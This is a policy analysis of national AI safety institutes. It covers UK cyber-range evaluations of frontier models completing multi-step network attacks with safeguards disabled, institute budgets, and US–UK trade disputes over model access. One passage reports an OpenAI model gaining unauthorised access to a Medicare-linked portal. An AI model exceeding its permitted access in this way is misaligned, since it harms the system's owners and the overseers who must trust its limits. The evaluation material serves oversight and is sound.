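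The conditions were also easier than those a regulator would face. The pilot and the language exercise used models that anyone could download, so no developer had to trust a foreign government with an unreleased one. The American and British institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024, as Hersey reported, but the two countries are close allies. The pilot teams got their maths scores to agree by correcting them together, whereas a regulator that received a finished report from abroad might never learn that the first version contained an error.

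A more useful exercise would give two institutes the same unreleased model and the same written method, and keep them from seeing each other's results. Each would report a score and say whether it was above a limit both governments had set beforehand. If they agreed on, say, 19 models out of 20, a regulator in either country would have good reason to accept the other institute's next report. The EU and Canada, which both belong to the Network, could prepare for their planned mutual recognition this way, starting with a few models.

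## The case for a national institute on AI and cybersecurity

The EU and Canada can plan to accept each other's AI safety assessments because both employ people who test models. A country without its own testers has to take a foreign report on trust or ignore it. Cybersecurity is a good subject for judging whether a mid-sized country should pay for its own testers, because every country has networks to defend and Britain's institute published detailed results in 2026.

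### How a cyber range measures ability

The puzzles in the Network's joint exercises mostly tested one hacking skill at a time. In a real attack, an intruder has to link dozens of steps across many computers and recover when something fails. Testers can check whether a model can do this by using a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network.

The UK's AI Security Institute built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small company network with weak defences. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The test works like this:

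1. The testers give the model access to the network and direct it to attack.
2. The model works alone until it controls the whole network or uses up its allowance of 100 million tokens.
3. The testers record how many of the 32 steps it completed.
4. They repeat the test, ten times for the newest models.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16 steps. A test that recorded only complete attacks would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that completed no steps, so counting steps gives some warning before a model succeeds.

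At a rate of three successes in ten, an attacker who tried five times would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network the early failures might alert somebody, but The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The institute also estimates the length of hacking task that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. This length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

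Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but the institute couldn't measure by how much because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Also, most of the human times in the collection are experts' estimates, because the institute had timed people on just over a third of the tasks.

### The results from April to December

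A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control equipment. Both versions had the same name, so a foreign certificate for "Claude Mythos Preview" would have been out of date almost immediately.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In earlier ranges the builders had left a weak route for the model to find, but they left none in Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke in anyway.

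| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended network | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened network, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
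| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. A model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5 percent of the time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs were also cheap. The median one took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

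### What the conditions change

The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are a better guide to what somebody could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards than to what an ordinary ChatGPT user can do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter controls on risky requests and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

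Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching for intruders. A good team might have noticed something in 15 hours, and would have had a better chance in the 42 hours the older model needed. The test can't show whether either model would have avoided detection.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended. The models had no login details, but they were roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also began inside the network, so the error barely weakens the comparison with earlier models. But it makes Zero Energy poor evidence that a model can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

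Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but less to search. Thesis9 quotes the institute's description of the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair as a description of the models' ability, since they might do better with more time or better instructions. It would be wrong about the damage they could do to a well-defended company, because the test had no defenders, who might have stopped them.

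An outsider can also use the results to check a developer's own safety rating. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition, and the institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

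Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that exploited new kinds of weakness. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones. An organisation that installs updates promptly and controls who can log in is still protected against many of them, so a country can start improving its defences without an AI institute.

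### Five institutes compared

Britain can run tests like these partly because it spends far more than other countries. *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) puts the British institute's allocation in the 2025 spending review at about A$460 million. That review set budgets for three to four years, so the institute probably gets A$115 million to A$155 million a year. Singapore's institute gets about A$11 million a year and Canada's about A$10 million. Australia's A$29.8 million over four years is about A$7.5 million a year, roughly a fifteenth to a twentieth of the British figure.

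| Country | Legal status and place in government | Yearly budget | Access to models | Cyber role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Research organisation in the science department | About A$115–155 million | By agreement, including some unreleased models | Builds ranges with advice from the NCSC |
| US | Part of NIST, which doesn't regulate | Part of NIST's budget | By agreement | Supplied software for the Network's cyber tests |
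| Canada | Linked to the innovation department | About A$10 million | Open models in joint tests | Tested agents for leaks and fraud in Farsi |
| Australia | Branch of the industry department, with no statutory powers | About A$7.5 million | Tests frontier models with unnamed "technical partners" | Helped run the Network's cyber tests |
| Singapore | Hosted by a university | About A$11 million | Open models; a national agreement with Microsoft to explore testing | Led joint tests of agents for data leaks |

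Staff numbers are harder to find than budgets, but budgets limit how many people an institute can hire. If a specialist costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, the Australian institute's whole budget would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for computers.

Singapore is seeking access through individual companies. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the country signed a memorandum with Microsoft in June on testing frontier models, after Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws had caused international concern.

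Britain separates the people who test models from the people who defend networks. The institute is in the science department, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency. Researchers in a civilian department can publish more easily, and developers may be more willing to share unreleased models with them than with an intelligence agency. The drawback is that the two organisations have to keep each other informed.

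The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, also relies on developers' consent. An executive order of 2 June required officials to write a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they finished it by the August deadline. The tests are meant to take place before a model is widely available, but a company can decline them. Other countries would learn the results only if the American government or the developer shared them.

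### How Australia set up its institute

Australia is the most useful example for a mid-sized country because it started late, spent little and has released some of its planning documents. Its government announced the institute on 25 November 2025. Officials planned to be testing frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026, just over five months later, which is about as long as Britain's institute took to build Zero Energy.

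They saved time by creating a branch inside an existing department instead of passing a law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a set of briefings for ministers, gives the branch four teams:

- one watches for new risks and for harm that has already happened
- one tests advanced models
- one advises agencies and regulators, and works with the intelligence services
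- one handles requests from the rest of government and tracks whether regulators act on the advice

The institute has no enforcement role and doesn't advise the public. A separate body, the National AI Centre, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses. The institute's small staff therefore doesn't have to answer thousands of enquiries, but the arrangement adds a step between a worrying test result and the companies that need to know about it.

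Australia signed a memorandum with Britain in May 2026, before its own institute was fully set up, and a similar agreement with Canada the same month. Under the memorandum with Britain, the two countries aim to share information on risks and testing methods, do joint research and support the Network, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The overview doesn't mention early access to British test results or to unreleased models, which Australian defenders would probably value most.

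By July the institute was testing frontier models, according to a speech by Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible, at Sydney's *AI Safety Forum*. He mentioned "technical partners" but did not name them or say whether developers had agreed to provide models before release. The institute's staff included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. Their first projects covered the risks of many AI agents interacting and how people can supervise very capable systems.

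In June, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government ordered a review in September, after OpenAI reported the breach. The institute could not have demanded an earlier report because it is an advisory body with no statutory powers.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. Developers operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation, secure their models and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers would also have to assess risks and disclose their safety frameworks. The government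 hadn't set a date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

Australia benefited from starting evaluations before creating a regulator. If parliament passes the law, the new regulator will have to decide what counts as a proper independent evaluation, and it can ask colleagues who have been running evaluations since the first half of the year. A government that creates the regulator first would have to recruit testers while developers were waiting for answers.

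### What a national body can add

The Zero Energy results show how an institute can help a country's defenders. The NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the day the results appeared. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the warning called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet.

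Anyone in the world could read that warning, so a country gains from its own institute only if it learns something earlier or something different. British testers ran GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November, and the institute published its results on 1 December. British officials could therefore have known the basic result four days before OpenAI's announcement and 18 days before the institute's results became public, enough time to install many security updates.

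A national institute can also run tests that foreign institutes won't. The joint exercises found that safeguards and automated graders perform differently from one language to another, and the British institute has little reason to test them in Icelandic or Khmer. The case is even stronger for local computer systems. A government could build a copy of its tax portal or of a typical regional hospital's network, and test how far the latest model can break into it. It would be reluctant to give a foreign government or a contractor such a detailed copy, which could reveal the real system's weaknesses.

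Regulators need the same testers to help them read developers' reports. Suppose a company tells a regulator that its model failed a cyber range ten times out of ten. An experienced tester would ask how many tokens the model was allowed to use. If it had 10 million, the result would be weak evidence of the model's limits, because the British institute found that models were still improving at 100 million. The tester would also ask whether the safeguards were on and which version of the model the company had used. A regulator without this help might accept the report because the number looks good.

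An institute also gives other countries a counterpart to work with. Australia's memorandum names the British and Australian institutes as partners. A country can take part in joint work without an institute, as Australian testers did when they helped run the Network's cyber exercise in 2025, before Australia had one. But it needs staff who can contribute, and they are easier to keep if their work has a permanent budget.

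### The alternatives

Expanding the cyber agency is the best alternative for a country that cares only about hacking. The agency already knows which attacks are happening and which companies to call. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which projects AI-enabled threats to 2028. A team of AI testers inside such an agency could pass on a warning without going through another department.

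The disadvantages depend on the country. Where the cyber agency belongs to an intelligence service, as in Britain, developers may hesitate to share models, and secrecy may prevent the testers from publishing. A cyber agency is also a strange place to study whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons or encourages teenagers to harm themselves. A government that expects to regulate AI more broadly will probably want a civilian institute that works closely with the agency.

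Relying on Britain or the United States costs almost nothing and is sensible for most tests. A small country doesn't need to repeat the Zero Energy test if it trusts the published result. But it can't choose which models the British institute tests. By December, the institute had run Zero Energy only on OpenAI's models, so a country whose banks had mostly bought a different developer's model would have learned little about that model.

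British access is not secure either. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute did test an unreleased OpenAI model in November. A country that depends on Britain for test results therefore also depends on developers choosing to share their models with Britain. Even a country with its own institute will depend on foreign models, but it will be better able to judge them. The title of the United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* describes this situation well.

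**Pooling with neighbours** would suit small countries with similar languages or laws. Five governments that each paid A$2 million a year would have A$10 million, about what Canada spends. They could share testers and computers, and the EU already does something similar through its AI Office. The members would have to agree in advance on who hears about bad findings first and what happens if the host government wants to delay sharing them. They might still refuse to share copies of their own networks, so each would need a few staff at home to work on those.

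**Buying private tests** gets results quickly, and private testers sometimes measure things that governments don't. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
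| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

These figures qualify the Zero Energy result. On the British range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did, which makes the gap look enormous. Irregular also found a large improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol already scored well above zero, and there was a level of difficulty that neither model could manage. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough or that there were few tasks.

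A private tester may depend on developers for access or future contracts, so it has a reason not to upset them. The government also needs somebody who can write the contract, choose the tests and notice when a result looks odd. Private testers work better alongside a small public team than in place of one.

### Objections

There may not be enough qualified people to staff many national institutes. Australia recruited from the British institute and Google DeepMind, and each such hire leaves a vacancy elsewhere. If twenty countries compete for the same few hundred specialists, they may mostly raise salaries, which is a good reason not to build twenty copies of the British institute. A small institute can instead train security professionals to run tests that others designed, and lend staff to Britain or Singapore for a year to learn how. It will still lose some of its best people to AI companies,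 so it should keep complete records and make sure at least two people know how each test works.

Another objection is that an institute can't do much if developers refuse to cooperate. British experience in 2026 supports this, and a smaller market has less to bargain with. Australia's answer is to make independent evaluation a condition of doing business there, enforced by a regulator. That could work for a rich country of nearly 30 million people, but a developer might avoid a smaller country. Without legal power, an institute can still test open models and products already on sale. It would usually have to test those products with their safeguards on, so it would learn more about what the public can do with them than about the models' full capabilities.

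Critics also worry that national institutes will duplicate each other's work. A second institute would waste a lot of effort if it built its own equivalent of Zero Energy, because designing, building and securing the range took five months. But it could borrow Zero Energy and repeat the twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra for about $2,000 in model costs at the median price. Repeating the runs might also catch mistakes such as the setup error, just as Singapore's maths score changed once other institutes had looked at its code.

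Borrowing a range would require trust, because a realistic one contains information that could help attackers, and a leaked one would be useless for later tests. The owner could let visiting testers run models on its own computers instead of sending copies of the range abroad.

The hardest objection to answer is that a focus on security crowds out work on other harms. Weatherall points to fake nude images, voice-cloning scams and chatbots that have isolated teenagers, all of which are already hurting Australians. Successful hacks are also easier to count than loneliness among teenagers is to measure, so an institute under pressure to show results will be tempted to run more cyber tests. Kate Conroy, who heads the Australian institute, plans to study both immediate and frontier harms, and Charlton expects consumer, medical and online-safety regulators to handle most everyday harms.

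That division makes sense if those regulators get money and technical help too. A$7.5 million a year can't pay for serious work on hacking, biological weapons, scams, discrimination and children's safety at once. A government that mainly wants a cyber institute should make that clear in the institute's name and mandate, and fund the other work separately. Otherwise the public may wrongly assume that somebody is checking whether chatbots are safe for children.

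### A minimum useful institute

A mid-sized country that already has a competent cyber agency could begin with five functions:

1. **Warning.** A member of staff reads every major foreign test result and tells the cyber agency within a day what it means for the country's networks.
2. **Borrowed tests.** The institute runs shared evaluations on models that people in the country actually use, including tests in its main languages.
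3. **One local range.** With the cyber agency, it builds a copy of one important public system and tests new models on it at least twice a year.
4. **Advice.** It reads developers' reports for regulators and records in writing why it accepted or rejected a foreign result.
5. **Joint work.** It has a named contact for other institutes and contributes to at least one exercise a year.

The Australian, Canadian and Singaporean budgets suggest a cost of between A$7 million and A$11 million a year. A plausible budget near the lower end, using assumed prices, might be:

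| Item | A$ million a year |
|---|---|
| 20 staff at A$250,000 each, including overheads | 5.0 |
| Secure computers and use of models | 1.0 |
| The local range | 1.5 |
| Exercises, exchanges of staff and private tests | 0.5 |
| Total | 8.0 |

Model use would be a small part of the budget. A hundred runs on a range like Zero Energy would cost less than $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. Most of the money would go on staff, and a government that cut their number to ten would probably have to drop the local range, the one function no other country can perform for it.

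A poorer country could start with five people inside its cyber agency for perhaps A$2 million a year and leave out the local range at first. No institute in the table operates on so little, so it is unclear how well this would work. The team could still interpret foreign results for a government that would otherwise have nobody to ask.

The institute can start as a branch of a department, as in Australia, because none of its five functions requires legal powers. From the beginning, its head should be able to warn the cyber agency without a minister's approval, and the institute should publish its methods and results unless publication would help attackers. If parliament later requires developers to accept evaluation, a separate regulator should hold the power to fine them, so that the testers don't have to negotiate for access with companies they might punish.

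After three years, the government should check whether the institute has warned defenders before the news was public, changed a regulator's decision, or found a problem that foreign testers had missed. If it has done none of these, the government should move the best staff to the cyber agency and close the institute.

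## What happened when trade bargaining met safety cooperation

Even a well-funded AI safety institute needs models from foreign developers and advice from foreign colleagues, and governments can cut off both. In 2025 and 2026 the United States was bargaining over tariffs, digital taxes and food rules with many of the governments that wanted to work with it on AI safety.

Supporters of linking trade and AI safety argue that a government is more likely to keep a safety promise if it would also lose trade benefits by breaking it. Opponents answer that the link lets a government unhappy about food rules or taxes suspend safety work to get its way. Britain's experience is useful evidence because its technology deal with the United States made the link explicit.

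### The US–UK technology deal

The American and British governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technologies. The text is in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and its British counterpart. Under the last of the deal's eight items on AI, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute were to work towards best practices for measuring AI models and setting standards, study what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The White House's summary, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' existing partnership.

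Most of the other AI items concern research and commerce, such as exporting the two countries' chips, data centres and models. One promotes "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", but neither country has to change a safety rule. The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Either side can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they can't agree on a date.

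Under a clause near the end of the text, the memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a May 2025 trade agreement that the two governments were still trying to implement. The United States could therefore hold back the whole technology deal, including its item on the institutes, without giving notice that it was leaving.

The United States suspended the deal within three months, and officials confirmed the suspension on 15 December, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The next day Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks first. The British government replied that it wanted to resume work "as quickly as possible", according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks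 to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*.

The suspension and its trade condition are on the public record, but the specific demands are less certain because they come from press reports. None of the reported disagreements is about rules for testing AI models. The Financial Times reported that American officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, adds digital taxes and online safety rules.

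Talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites, but by late October they had only partly revived it. The two sides still disagreed about online safety and Britain's digital services tax, which takes 2 percent of the revenue that search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax applies only to companies with more than £500 million in worldwide revenue from such services and more than £25 million from British users, and many of those companies are American. The United States has threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. Andy Burnham's government, which replaced Keir Starmer's, has said it is willing to discuss the tax.

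Neither government appears to have announced that the deal is fully in operation again, but British ministers still seem to like the format. In June the business secretary, Peter Kyle, suggested a similar partnership with the EU (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

### Whether the institutes stopped working together

The institutes probably kept working together, at least through the Network. No official appears to have said that their joint work stopped, and the White House memorandum leaves earlier agreements between the two countries unchanged. Suspending the 2025 deal didn't cancel the separate memorandum on AI testing that the governments had signed in April 2024.

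The Network also continued its work. Its members met in the same month as the suspension, and the guidance they finished the following July is based mostly on an American draft.

This evidence covers work among many countries, so it doesn't show whether the two institutes exchanged staff as planned or tested fewer models together in 2026. The suspension may have slowed their bilateral work, but they haven't published enough about it for outsiders to tell.

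The older memorandum probably protected the institutes because it didn't depend on a trade deal. For illustration, suppose a separate safety agreement has a 10 percent chance each year of collapsing in a dispute about safety. Suppose also that linking it to trade halves that risk, because each government has more to lose. The linked agreement would also collapse if the trade deal did.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk from safety disputes | Yearly risk from trade disputes | Chance of lasting three years |
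|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety agreement | 10% | None | 73% |
| Linked to an unstable trade deal | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| Linked to a stable trade deal | 5% | 2% | 81% |

The second row is (0.95 × 0.80)³, or about 44 percent. Even if the link removed every safety dispute, the agreement would have a 51 percent chance of lasting, which is still worse than having no link. In this example, linking helps only when the trade deal is very stable.

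The calculation treats every collapse as permanent, which is too pessimistic because governments can restart talks. But the US–UK trade deal was closer to the second row than to the third. The EU and Canada hope to align standards through their trade agreement, which looks like a safer basis because it is an older, binding treaty.

### The dispute over unreleased models

The next problem did affect testing. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos model in the summer of 2026 because the Commerce Department worried that people could bypass its safeguards. The administration later restored access. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was choosing which companies could use new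 models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. Jones reports that the company had never before released a model without submitting it to the British institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. In the same week, the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it still had access to at least one American developer.

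On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". Kelly noted that two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

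For a testing institute, having to wait until another country finishes its review can be nearly as bad as being refused access. If the American review ends on the day a model goes on sale, the British institute can still test the model but can't warn anyone in advance.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The main account in English-language media abroad was a Reuters story based on the Telegraph's report, which The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately reply to Reuters. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) also summarises the Telegraph's report. It attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the British institute regained access to models from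 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Much of this story depends on unnamed people:

| Event | What people said publicly | What newspapers reported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025: technology deal suspended | Kratsios set a condition about trade; Britain said it wanted to resume | The particular demands on food and industrial goods |
| Early September 2026: Mythos 5.1 withheld | Anthropic said only US organisations had it; the British institute's director acknowledged the lack of access | That Anthropic was following the White House's wishes |
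| September 2026: request to withhold models | No public statement from the White House | Politico cited a US official and another person; a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| October 2026: reversal | No public statement from the White House | The Telegraph's report, which other outlets repeated |

The British institute's own work provides some independent evidence of the reversal. By 10 November it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, so at least one American company was sharing an unreleased model again within five weeks of the Telegraph's report. The test doesn't show whether Anthropic and Google had also resumed sharing.

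The reports also differ on how strong the instruction was. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop, while Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), another Reuters story, says it "asked". A company can refuse a request, but one that had just been through an export ban might not feel free to.

### Was the request about trade?

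The timing makes trade a plausible cause. Britain and the United States argued about digital taxes all summer. On 4 September, around the time of the Mythos 5.1 release, Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026) reported another American complaint.

Other evidence suggests that the motive was security. The American official gave a security reason, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from organisations in every foreign country, including those with no dispute over digital taxes. No report mentions anything that Britain was to give in return for access, and access can't serve as leverage unless the other side knows what it must give. In the same week as the Politico report, the two governments announced a partnership on military AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).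 Security is therefore the better explanation on present evidence, though officials can have more than one motive.

A documented mechanism links the December suspension to trade, because the memorandum contained a trade condition and Kratsios publicly used it. For the September request, only the order of events suggests a link, and that can't settle the matter by itself. Researchers could learn more by checking whether American officials treated the Canadian, Japanese and Australian institutes the same way. If allies on good trading terms faced the same wait, the trade explanation would be much weaker.

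Even the suspension is a single case, so it shows that a trade dispute can interrupt a linked agreement on technology, but not how often that happens. News coverage may also make linking look worse than it is, because when the threat of tariffs deters a government from breaking a safety promise, there is no event to report.

The September dispute also showed how fragile informal cooperation can be. The British institute had no treaty right to access the models, so a request to two companies was enough to interrupt its work. A treaty right might not have prevented this, because recent American trade agreements let each government decide what its essential security requires. Such a right might at least have obliged American officials to state their reasons to the British government.

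### The clauses on dealing with other countries

The United States has more leverage over smaller countries and has used it to obtain written commitments on digital trade. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed or threatened high tariffs on most of its trading partners, then offered better terms in exchange for concessions. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, lists ten partners that had concluded binding Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with the United States by August 2026: Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. It classes the American deals with Britain, the EU, India and South Korea as preliminary.

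Unlike treaties with arbitration panels, these agreements let a government act under its own law if it thinks its partner has broken a promise, though it should first consult the partner "when practicable". Most also state that they don't prevent either side from imposing new tariffs for reasons such as national security. Cambodia formally has the same right as the United States, but American tariffs can do far more damage to Cambodia than Cambodian tariffs can do to the United States.

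Several of the agreements also restrict the partner's dealings with other countries. A post on a trade-law blog, *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals*, sets out the wording in the nine agreements that were then available:

| Partner | If it wants a new digital trade agreement with another country |
|---|---|
| Malaysia, Cambodia | It must consult the United States first if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" |
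| Indonesia | It must "communicate" with the United States first, under the same condition |
| Bangladesh | The United States may end its own agreement and restore tariffs if the other country jeopardises essential US interests and consultations fail |
| Guatemala | The United States may do the same if the agreement is with "certain countries", which the clause doesn't name |
| Taiwan | The United States may do the same if the agreement is with a "covered nation", a legal category that includes China and Russia |
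| Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador | No such clause |

A duty to consult is weaker than a veto, because Malaysia could hear American objections to a planned agreement and sign it anyway. But the clause doesn't say who decides whether an agreement jeopardises essential American interests, so a cautious government would probably consult about anything important. It would also know that the United States could respond with tariffs.

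The threats in the Guatemalan and Bangladeshi agreements are weaker than they look. Both refer to tariffs under an executive order of April 2025, and the US Supreme Court has since struck those tariffs down. The United States would need another legal basis for new ones.

Whether these clauses affect AI safety depends mostly on the form of the other agreement. If Malaysia negotiated a digital trade agreement with the EU that included an article on accepting each other's AI safety tests, it might have to discuss the whole agreement with American officials before signing. If a Malaysian institute and the EU's AI Office instead signed a memorandum on testing methods, the clause wouldn't apply, because such a memorandum isn't a trade agreement. Separate agreements between institutes therefore have a clear advantage for countries bound by these clauses.

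### The clauses that could reach safety rules

All ten agreements ban discrimination against American digital services or products. This is more relevant to AI safety than the duty to consult, because a model that people use over the internet is very likely a digital service. Eight of the ten also have a wider article on services. Malaysia's is unusual because it automatically gives the United States any commitment on services that Malaysia makes in a trade agreement with a country outside ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. If Malaysia promised in such an agreement to accept safety assessments from European firms, American firms could claim the same treatment. That could lead Malaysia to accept assessments from more countries, or it could make Malaysia reluctant to promise this to anyone.

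The agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia also bar these countries from demanding certain kinds of access as a condition of doing business. *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025) quotes the Cambodian clause as covering a "particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge". The phrase "other proprietary knowledge" makes the clause broader than the source-code clauses in older treaties. Developers could argue that it covers model weights, which those treaties don't mention.

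The Cambodian clause has an exception for a regulator or court that needs source code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination. As Giardini describes it, the exception refers only to source code, so the ban could still stop a Cambodian regulator from demanding a developer's weights for an investigation. Malaysia negotiated further exceptions, including for critical infrastructure and government purchases. Neither clause prevents a regulator from testing a model through its ordinary interface.

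The United States has taken a different approach with the EU, which hasn't accepted such clauses. On 24 July 2026, Trump announced an investigation into the EU's trade practices over billions of dollars in penalties on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. Such an investigation, under Section 301 of a 1974 trade law, can lead to tariffs.

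The large European fines that Giardini lists came from other laws. In 2025 the EU fined Google €2.95 billion for distorting competition in advertising technology, and fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its rules for large digital platforms. The AI Office couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until nine days after Trump's announcement, and it doesn't appear to have fined any yet.

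| American measure | Does it reach AI safety rules? |
|---|---|
| Bans on discriminatory digital services taxes | No |
| Duties to consult or communicate | Only when the safety terms are part of a digital trade agreement |
| Bans on discriminating against US digital services | Yes, if a rule treats American models worse than comparable ones |
| Limits on demanding technology or source code (Cambodia, Malaysia) | Yes, if access is a condition of doing business |
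| Investigation of EU fines | Not directly, but a fine under the AI Act could provoke a similar response |

### Discrimination and the right to regulate

American officials argue that foreign digital rules often single out American companies without mentioning nationality. They say a government can set a threshold so high that only Google, Apple and a few others exceed it, then fine them billions. Giardini quotes a statement in which one US official called the European fines a "novel form of economic extortion".

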